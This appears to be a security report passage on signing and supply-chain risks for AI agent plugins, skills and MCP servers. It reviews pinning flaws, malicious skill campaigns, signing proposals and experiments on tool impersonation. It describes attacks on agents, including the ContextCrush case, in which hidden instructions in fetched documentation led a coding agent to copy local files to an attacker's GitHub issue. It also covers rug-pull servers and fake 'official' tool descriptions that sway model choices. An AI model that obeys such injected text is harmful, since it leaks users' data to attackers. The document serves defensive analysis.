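Bloom argues that AI agents make such flaws more dangerous because they install so much software without anyone reviewing it. It estimates from data on dozens of organizations that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's. These are a vendor's unverified estimates from its own data, and they exclude each package's dependencies. If they are even roughly right, a person approving every package that agents install on a developer's computer would have to review more than ten a day.

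### Plugins that were not the pinned version

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can load plugins, which are bundles of skills and other add-ons, from online marketplaces. A marketplace can "pin" a plugin to one commit, so that users receive the version someone reviewed even if its author later changes the code. On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR announced that four leading coding agents had failed to enforce these pins. *Plugin4Shell*, AIR's report, names Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. AIR also sells a plugin marketplace, and it states in the report that customers of that marketplace were not affected.

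A pin is the fingerprint of the approved version. The agent should download the plugin, compute its fingerprint, and stop if the result differs from the pin. All four agents requested the pinned version but skipped the comparison. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could label other code so that the request returned it, and the agent would report that it had installed the pinned version. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as one line of code that compares the installed version with the pin.

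Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace moved its pin to a newer version, the agent repeated the faulty procedure, so an attacker could reach people who had installed the plugin long before. AIR therefore calls the flaw "zero-click". The attacker still had to control the repository of a plugin the victim had installed, either as its author or by hijacking the author's account.

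The agents' makers responded very differently:

| Agent | Fix | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released 16 June | None in the release notes |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0, which AIR checked on 12 August | The list of changes includes the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | None found by late September | GitHub forbids the misleading labels on its own site |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the program |

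Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), a small blog's review of the vendors' pages, found no formal security notice from any of the four vendors. It also found that GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins as safe from later changes to the repository. Users who relied on that description had no reason to check for themselves. Microsoft's customers had relied on its description of the driver blocklist in much the same way.

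GitHub's reply is partly convincing, because most versions of the attack need a label that looks like a commit's fingerprint, and GitHub refuses to create one. ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports the researchers' objection that Copilot also accepts plugins from other sites. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) names Bitbucket and privately run servers among those that allow such labels. AIR's headline figure of "millions of agents affected" seems to overstate real exposure, since it includes people who get all their plugins from GitHub. Gemini CLI is an exception, because its version of the flaw doesn't need such a label.

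Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity, which Help Net Security describes as built without this pinning system. That would rule out the flaw of ignoring pins, but users still need a way to make sure that a plugin doesn't change after it is reviewed.

AIR built working attacks against all four agents, but did not report that criminals had used the method. Signing the marketplace's catalogue would not have helped, because the catalogue was correct and the agents installed something else. A signature by the plugin's author would have helped if the attacker had hijacked only the repository and the agent had required a signature from the author's key, but a malicious author could have signed the replacement too. The case is good evidence that recipients can fail to make the checks signing depends on, since four vendors independently built software that received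 a precise fingerprint and did not compare it with the code it installed.

### Skills that needed no forged signature

The largest known wave of malicious agent skills did not have to pass a signature check. The skills were on ClawHub, a public catalogue for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In early February 2026, the security company Koi Security reported that it had examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious. It attributed 335 to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Many posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, and had instructions to install a "prerequisite" first, which was a program that stole passwords.

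At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. The attackers could upload skills under new names, so they had no reason to steal a key or hijack a respected project. If ClawHub had required authors to sign with keys they made themselves, as Android long did, the attackers could have made the keys in seconds. Checking authors' identities would have made the campaign more expensive, though the attackers might have bought identities, as criminals do to get Windows certificates.

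By Koi's count, about 12% of the skills it examined were malicious. The count comes from a vendor and covers one catalogue, and nearly all the malicious skills came from a single campaign, so it doesn't show how common malicious skills are elsewhere. It also doesn't measure how many people installed them.

AIR reported a different kind of failure, in which an attacker takes over a skill that people already use. It says the repositories behind 925 such skills were taken over, affecting 134,000 agents. These numbers are unverified, and AIR's summary doesn't make clear how many of the takeovers were its own demonstrations. If the takeovers happened as AIR describes, they are a stronger argument for signing than ClawHavoc. An agent that stored the original author's key, as an Android phone does, would have rejected an update from someone who controlled the repository but didn't have the key.

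AIR's demonstration in June 2026 avoided even that safeguard. The company wrote a skill that linked to outside content, then changed that content after the skill passed review. AIR says it gained control of more than 26,000 agents this way, while Help Net Security reports only that the skill spread to that many before its removal. The count is AIR's own and does not measure how many of those agents would have carried out a harmful instruction, or how many people would have noticed.

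The skill's own files did not have to change, so a signature on them would have stayed valid and a correctly enforced pin would have matched. Windows has had a similar problem with signed drivers that mainly downloaded other drivers. The boundary between code and content is harder to draw for an agent, because a web page that the model reads can work as an instruction even though it contains no program. A signature could cover the linked text only if the skill included a copy or fingerprint of it and the agent refused any other text. The author would then have to release a new version of the skill to correct the linked page.

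## Which code-signing failures carry over to signed agent tools

A past failure of code signing should recur with agent tools only if the condition that caused it is still present. For example, Stuxnet's makers could use Realtek's signing key because Realtek had a long-lived key to steal. The same theft can't happen to a publisher that has no long-lived key. These conditions also depend on how an agent gets its tools. Packages run on the user's computer, skills are folders of files, and remote servers run on a computer the user can't inspect.

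### What publishers sign and what agents check

NVIDIA signs the skills that teach agents to use its software. According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the signature is a separate file in the skill's folder and covers everything else there, including the instructions, scripts and reference documents. Before signing, NVIDIA scans the skill for malicious code and hidden instructions, and writes a "skill card" that lists its owner, dependencies and known risks. According to NVIDIA's *Agent Skill Trust Pipeline*, the scan checks whether the skill is safe, while the signature only confirms that the shipped skill is the one NVIDIA reviewed.

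Developers have to check the signature themselves. They download NVIDIA's root certificate, install a verification program and run it on the skill's folder. In strict mode, the check fails if somebody has added a file since NVIDIA signed. NVIDIA recommends strict mode for production but turns it off in the example command in its announcement, where it describes the signing as an experiment. An added file can do harm even if every signed file is intact. Python normally looks for modules first in the folder of the script it is running, so an added file with the same name as a standard module can run in its place. Authenticode had a similar gap because its hash leaves out part of the file.

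Developers who follow NVIDIA's instructions also download the root certificate from the GitHub repository that holds the skills. An intruder who took over that repository could replace the skills, the signatures and the certificate together. Developers who had saved the certificate earlier would notice, but new ones would not.

The official MCP Registry, a central list of MCP servers that is still in preview, checks publishers' names. A publisher logs in through GitHub, or proves control of a domain by putting a public key in the domain's settings or on its website. The publisher can then use server names that begin with that account or domain. The registry stores only descriptions of servers, and the packages stay on npm, PyPI and similar sites (MCP Registry). To link a package to its description, the publisher must put the server's registry name inside the package. Remote servers have no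 such link. MCP Registry's *Remote Servers* states that the registry doesn't check whether a publisher controls the web address it lists, so anyone can list a server they don't control under their own name.

A user's agent runs few checks by default. For MCPB, a format for ready-to-run servers, the publisher supplies the file's hash, and MCP Registry's *Package Types* states that agents compare it with the download before installing. This catches a file swapped after the listing, but not a dishonest listing. Claude Code and Codex have compared plugins with their pinned versions only since the summer of 2026. An agent also confirms a remote server's domain when it connects over HTTPS. No major agent is known to refuse a skill or tool definition for lacking a publisher's signature.

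### Proposals to sign tool definitions

A standard MCP tool definition contains nothing that proves who wrote it or whether it has changed. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that the publisher sign the whole definition, including the name, description, input format, version and required permissions. The agent's software verifies the signature and then looks up the version the user previously approved. If the tool or version is new, the software asks the user. If the content has changed under the same version number, the software logs possible tampering and again asks the user. If the version is older than the approved one, the response depends on the agent's own policy.

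ETDI therefore refuses a tool only when its signature is bad, and even then it allows the agent to show a warning instead. Every routine update asks the user for approval, so users could learn to click through these prompts as they did with Windows' warnings. Bhatt and colleagues also leave open how agents learn which keys to trust. The keys could come with the agent, from a registry or through certificate authorities. This choice matters at least as much as the signature format, because it determines how hard it is for an impostor to get a key accepted.

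*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a check before every tool call. The system turns each request into a manifest, a structured record of what the user sees, what the tool will receive and when the request was made. It applies a policy, signs the manifest, and verifies the signature before the tool runs. It also logs the result, so an auditor can later establish that somebody authorized the call and nobody altered it, though the log can't show what the tool did with the data.

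### The old failures in packages, skills and remote servers

The table compares agent tools with signed Windows software. "Worsens" means the condition that caused the failure is stronger for agent tools than it was for Windows software.

| Failure | Condition that caused it | Packages | Skills | Remote servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key or account theft | One secret or login is enough to publish as somebody else | Recurs | Recurs | Worsens |
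| Hijacked builds | Publishers sign whatever an automatic process produces | Recurs | Weakens | Worsens |
| Purchased or lookalike identities | Accepted names are cheap | Worsens | Worsens | Worsens |
| Breached issuers | One organization can vouch for any publisher | Recurs | Recurs | Recurs |
| Unchecked signatures | Checking is optional | Recurs | Recurs | Worsens |
| Late or ineffective revocation | Withdrawals don't reach computers that already have the file | Recurs | Recurs | Weakens |
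| Exceptions for old software | Customers depend on files that would fail a strict rule | Weakens, except for old dependencies | Weakens | Weakens |
| Honest but dangerous components | Attackers can misuse a legitimate component's powers | Worsens | Worsens | Worsens |

**Key or account theft.** Trusted publishing doesn't stop a thief who takes over the publisher's account, as happened to dforge-mcp. The MCP Registry reduces this risk slightly by letting only an organization's owners publish under its GitHub name, so an ordinary member's account isn't enough. Publishers who identify themselves by domain still hold a private key. If a thief copies that key, the publisher can cancel it by deleting the matching public key from the domain's settings, without having to persuade a CA. An intruder on a remote server may not need to publish anything, because he can change what the tool does without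 changing its listing or signed definition.

**Hijacked builds.** The TanStack attack showed that an automatic build can attach a genuine attestation to malware. Skills are less exposed because they usually aren't compiled. Users receive the text and scripts that the author wrote, so anyone can compare a signed skill with its source. Users of a remote server can't make that comparison because they never receive the program. The signing process can still fail for skills, though. NVIDIA copies skills into its catalogue daily from its product teams' repositories, and says the process can include human review. A harmful instruction that got past a product team and the scanner would receive NVIDIA's signature.

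**Purchased or lookalike identities.** Criminals paid at least $350 for a code-signing certificate in 2017. A name in the MCP Registry requires only a GitHub account, which is free, or a domain, which costs a few dollars a year. These names identify an account or a domain, not a company as a certificate does. Someone still has to notice when a name only resembles the one they wanted. Singh's SafeDep article *The State of MCP Registries* observes that lookalike names remain a problem despite the registry's checks. NVIDIA avoids the problem by signing only its own skills under its own root certificate. If every publisher did this, users would have to decide whether to trust hundreds of root certificates.

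**Breached issuers.** Unlike Windows' many CAs, the MCP Registry is a single body, and its mistakes affect every kind of listing. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781*, published in a public vulnerability database in May 2026, describes one such mistake. When a publisher listed a container image, the registry was supposed to confirm that the image named that publisher's server. If the site hosting the image replied that it was getting too many requests, the registry skipped the check and accepted the listing, following the same soft-fail policy as Windows' revocation checks. Publishers could claim images they didn't control until version 1.7.9 of the registry fixed the flaw. OSV rates the severity as low, and the flaw didn't let anyone change an image.

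GitHub is probably the more important target. It hosts the source code of many tools, runs their builds, identifies publishers to the MCP Registry and owns npm. One stolen GitHub account can therefore satisfy several checks that appear independent.

The failure to check signatures has already recurred with packages and skills, since most agents and installers leave the check to the user. For remote servers, the HTTPS check confirms only the domain. Even a careful user has no signature to check for the code that answers the agent's requests.

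**Late or ineffective revocation.** A registry can withdraw a tool without waiting for a CA, but the withdrawal may not reach every copy. MCP Registry's *Moderation Policy* explains that removing a server changes its status to "deleted" and normally leaves its description available. Other catalogues copy the list, perhaps once an hour, and can decide whether to drop deleted servers. The package itself stays on npm or PyPI until that registry removes it, and none of these steps affects a copy already on a user's computer. Revocation also depends on someone finding the malware. The MCP Registry leaves security scanning to the package registries and the catalogues that copy its list, and tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". NVIDIA's instructions for checking a skill require only the skill, its signature and the root certificate, not a list of withdrawn skills, so a skill that NVIDIA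 later found to be harmful would still pass.

Remote servers are easier to stop because the agent has to contact them for every call. An honest operator can fix a faulty tool for all users at once, and an agent's maker could block a malicious server's address. Withdrawing the server's name from the registry might not be enough because several names can point to the same address.

**Exceptions for old software.** The MCP registry is already accumulating exceptions, although MCP dates only from 2024 and the registry's operators still reserve the right to make breaking changes. The registry's documentation describes one method of connecting to remote servers as outdated but lets publishers keep offering it to existing clients. A new MCP server may also depend on old npm packages that lack attestations. A rule that strictly required attestations would have to exempt those packages or reject the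 server.

**Legitimate but dangerous components.** An attacker normally needs administrator rights to install a flawed driver, but an agent's tools are already installed, so the attacker may only have to get some text in front of the model. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* describes a case called ContextCrush. A developer asked a coding agent for help, and the agent fetched documentation containing hidden instructions to read local files and copy their contents into a GitHub issue that the attacker controlled. Every tool the agent used could have been signed and free of faults.

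The article reports that the security vendor Noma found that half of the MCP servers that could communicate with the outside world also took in untrusted input and had access to sensitive data. The MCP Registry's policy is to keep servers with known vulnerabilities listed, whereas Microsoft at least tries to block the most dangerous drivers.

### The case for optimism

The best reason for optimism is that a few companies make the most widely used agents, and each could refuse unsigned tools by default. Apple did the same with unsigned apps on the iPhone, where signing has worked best. Publishers would quickly start signing their tools if they lost users by not doing so. Automatic attestations would also make signing cheaper than it was for Windows developers.

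Agent makers could also introduce such a rule without breaking decades of older products, the problem that held Microsoft back with drivers. Most skills are only months old, many are mostly readable text, and their authors can still sign them.

People start to ignore warnings they see often, but a program compares two hashes the same way every time. In one proposed system for agents, verifying a credential and the tools it covers takes only about 97 microseconds. If a registry withdraws a tool, every agent could detect this before its next use and stop running the tool, as iPhones stopped running Facebook's internal apps when Apple revoked the company's enterprise certificate.

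This is a credible plan for stopping altered copies and swapped versions, and the fix that Claude Code and Codex made for pinned plugins shows that part of it works. Refusing unsigned tools in general is harder. Apple controlled the only official source of iPhone apps, whereas agent makers compete partly on how many tools their products can use. A company that refused unsigned tools would be at a disadvantage until most publishers signed their tools.

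The argument that programs don't get tired applies only if a program makes the decision. ETDI leaves decisions about new and changed tools to the user, and users get tired. An agent maker could let the model decide instead, but the tool's text might lead it to approve the tool. The check that refuses tools therefore has to be ordinary code that the model can't override.

Central withdrawal also requires the agent to reach the registry, and the MCP Registry doesn't guarantee availability. During an outage, an agent could refuse to start tools, which would annoy its users, or start them anyway and risk running a withdrawn one. Checking a recent local copy of the withdrawal list would be a reasonable compromise, though the agent would learn of new withdrawals after some delay.

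### Servers that change behind a signed definition

Replacing a signed Windows program breaks its signature, but the operator of a remote server can replace the program behind a tool at any time without changing the tool's signed definition. Honest operators routinely do this to fix bugs.

Bhatt and colleagues call the malicious version a "rug pull". In their example, a user approves a tool that downloads pictures and sets them as the desktop background. Weeks later the provider, or someone who has broken into the server, changes the program so that it also uploads financial documents, but keeps the name and version number. As a remedy, ETDI's signed definition includes a hash of the server's interface description, which specifies the requests the server accepts. A changed interface then requires a new version and a new approval.

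This would catch a tool that started to ask for additional input. It would not catch the wallpaper tool, because uploading documents doesn't require a different interface. Something else would have to enforce the tool's declared permissions. If the tool runs on the user's computer, the operating system can do so. If it runs remotely, the agent can limit what it sends but can't control what happens to the data afterwards.

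In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) describes a related problem, "silent capability escalation", in which an agent acquires new tools while its credentials stay valid. For example, a company might certify an agent to write and test code, and the agent might then install a web browser from a plugin marketplace. The systems that accept its credentials don't detect that it can now do more.

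Zhou's solution ties the agent's certificate to its complete set of tools. For each tool *i*, the certificate's issuer records an identifier *id*ᵢ, a version *v*ᵢ, a hash *h*ᵢ and the permissions *P*ᵢ. The issuer puts all the entries into a fixed order and format, and hashes the result:

*H* = SHA-256(canonical({(*id*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ, *P*ᵢ)}))

When the agent asks to use a password or account, the verifier recomputes *H* from the agent's current tools. If the result differs from the value in the certificate, the verifier denies access until a person or organization authorizes the new set. In Zhou's tests the framework, which also covers the agent's model and its records, detected all seven attack scenarios without a false alarm. Zhou chose the scenarios, so the tests show that the mechanism works as designed but not how well it would stop an attacker looking for gaps.

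The protection depends on what *h*ᵢ covers. For an open-source tool, *h*ᵢ is a hash of the source code, so changing the program changes *H*. For a closed-source tool, *h*ᵢ covers only the name, version and interface, so the wallpaper tool would pass again. Even when a remote server's source code is public, users can't tell from a hash whether the operator is running that code.

Updates are also a problem. Noma notes that many agents fetch the latest version of an MCP server whenever they load it. Under Zhou's rule, each new version would invalidate the agent's certificate, and a busy company would be tempted to approve updates automatically. Pinning a version prevents surprise changes but delays security fixes. Noma considers skills safer because they are usually static files that somebody updates by hand. This is less true of skills in plugins, which Claude Code and Codex update in the background.

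### Text that steers a model

Analysts can run a suspicious program on an isolated computer and watch what it does. But a skill's instructions do nothing until a model reads them, and their effect depends on the rest of the conversation, so a reviewer may test a skill many times without seeing the harmful behaviour. NVIDIA's scanner checks for mismatches between a skill's stated purpose, the access it requests and what its files do, which should catch crude cases.

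The cause of the damage is also harder to find afterwards. Noma notes that a company can record when an agent loaded a skill and when it deleted a file, but has to guess whether the skill led to the deletion. Microsoft based Authenticode on accountability, which is a weaker deterrent if nobody can show which signed instruction caused the harm. CAs and registries would also have less evidence for withdrawing a skill.

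### Signed tools that leak data

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi et al., 2026) tested what a malicious tool can do when its signature is genuine. The paper assumed a stricter client than today's agents, one that stores the publisher's key and verifies every new release. In its scenario, the attacker controls the whole release, and the tool does its advertised job.

The main test used a tool that extracts text from scanned documents by sending them to an outside service. An agent called it six times with personnel, board, finance and public documents. Hidden code kept documents from earlier calls and added them to a later, permitted request. In the paper's example, a salary sheet goes out with an invoice, although the service is cleared to receive only the invoice.

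The signature check let this through in all three trials. So did MCPGuard-Dynamic, an open-source program from Meta that restricts which files a tool can read and which internet hosts it can contact. With its strongest controls on, it blocked a cruder tool that sent documents to a host not on its permitted list. The researchers generated 91 variants of such attacks. A list of permitted hosts stopped all 71 that sent data to the attacker's own host, but none of the 20 that used a permitted host.

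Aun and colleagues treat this as a limit of host lists rather than a fault in Meta's program, which doesn't promise to inspect data sent to a permitted host. An attacker gains only if they can read the data that the permitted service receives. A publisher can do so when its tool sends data to the publisher's own service.

Their remedy is to assume that the tool may be malicious and restrict the data it can access. The computer starts the tool once without any user data, then makes a fresh copy of it for each call and discards the copy afterwards. If a call involves destinations with different clearances, the computer makes separate copies and gives each one only the documents that its destination is cleared to receive. The copy that contacts the text-extraction service never holds the salary sheet, so it can't leak the sheet. The researchers detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, while the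 other defences they tested leaked in between 5.9% and 74.5% of runs. Calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds.

The same team designed the attacks and the defence, and each result in the comparison with MCPGuard-Dynamic is based on only three trials. Somebody also has to label the documents and decide who may receive them, which many households and small companies won't do. The method doesn't prevent a tool from sending harmful commands to a permitted service. But it limits the damage from a malicious signed tool, as the iPhone's sandbox did with XcodeGhost, without anyone having to recognize the malware.

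### One tool mistaken for another

When a user double-clicks a program, Windows checks the file that the user chose. With an agent, the model chooses the tool, perhaps from dozens by different publishers. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) tested whether an attacker could get the model to choose the wrong one.

The researchers connected an agent to two MCP servers. The legitimate server offered a tool that fetches a dataset and stores it, and the attacker's server offered one other tool. The researchers varied three parts of the attacker's tool definition. The name was either unrelated or identical to the legitimate one. The description was unrelated, copied, or a version of the original with added claims such as "officially verified". The input format either suited the task or didn't. For each of the 12 combinations, five models received ten wordings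 of the same request, five times each, for 3,000 trials in total. Half the wordings stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider.

The table shows the share of trials in which the model chose the attacker's tool. The figures in brackets are the share in which it asked the user to clarify or declined to choose.

| Attacker's tool | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 |
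|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name only | 2% (0%) | 0% (2%) | 0% (20%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Same name and description | 0% (0%) | 0% (22%) | 0% (46%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Same name and description, suitable inputs | 100% (0%) | 6% (94%) | 84% (16%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Unrelated name, "official" description, suitable inputs | 4% (0%) | 0% (22%) | 42% (56%) | 20% (0%) | 50% (0%) |

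Copying a tool's name was almost harmless by itself. The attack worked when the attacker's tool also had an input format that suited the task, presumably because the models otherwise recognized that the tool couldn't do the job. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely chose the attacker's tool but usually asked the user, who would then need some other way to tell the two tools apart.

The 100% figures are good evidence that models can't distinguish two tools with the same name, description and inputs, but weaker evidence that they are biased towards the attacker's. Such tools give a model almost nothing to choose by, and a random choice would favour the attacker only half the time. The order of the tools, or the way the agent's software handles duplicate names, may explain why the attacker's tool was always chosen.

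The last row of the table is more worrying because no names collided. The researchers repeated that test with five unrelated names, and GPT-5.4 chose the attacker's tool in 25% of trials and DeepSeek V3 in 70%. The models seem to have given weight to an unsupported claim that the tool was official. The experiment covered only one task and one legitimate tool, and the attacker's server was already connected, so the figures don't show how often such attacks would succeed in ordinary use.

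Anbiaee and colleagues conclude that agents should tie each tool to a verified provider. A signature could identify the provider, and the agent's software could then block a second publisher from reusing an approved tool's name. This would stop the identical copies but not the tool that has its own name and is presented as official, because its signature would be valid and would correctly identify its publisher. The software would also have to determine which publisher the user wanted for the task, and most requests don't mention one.
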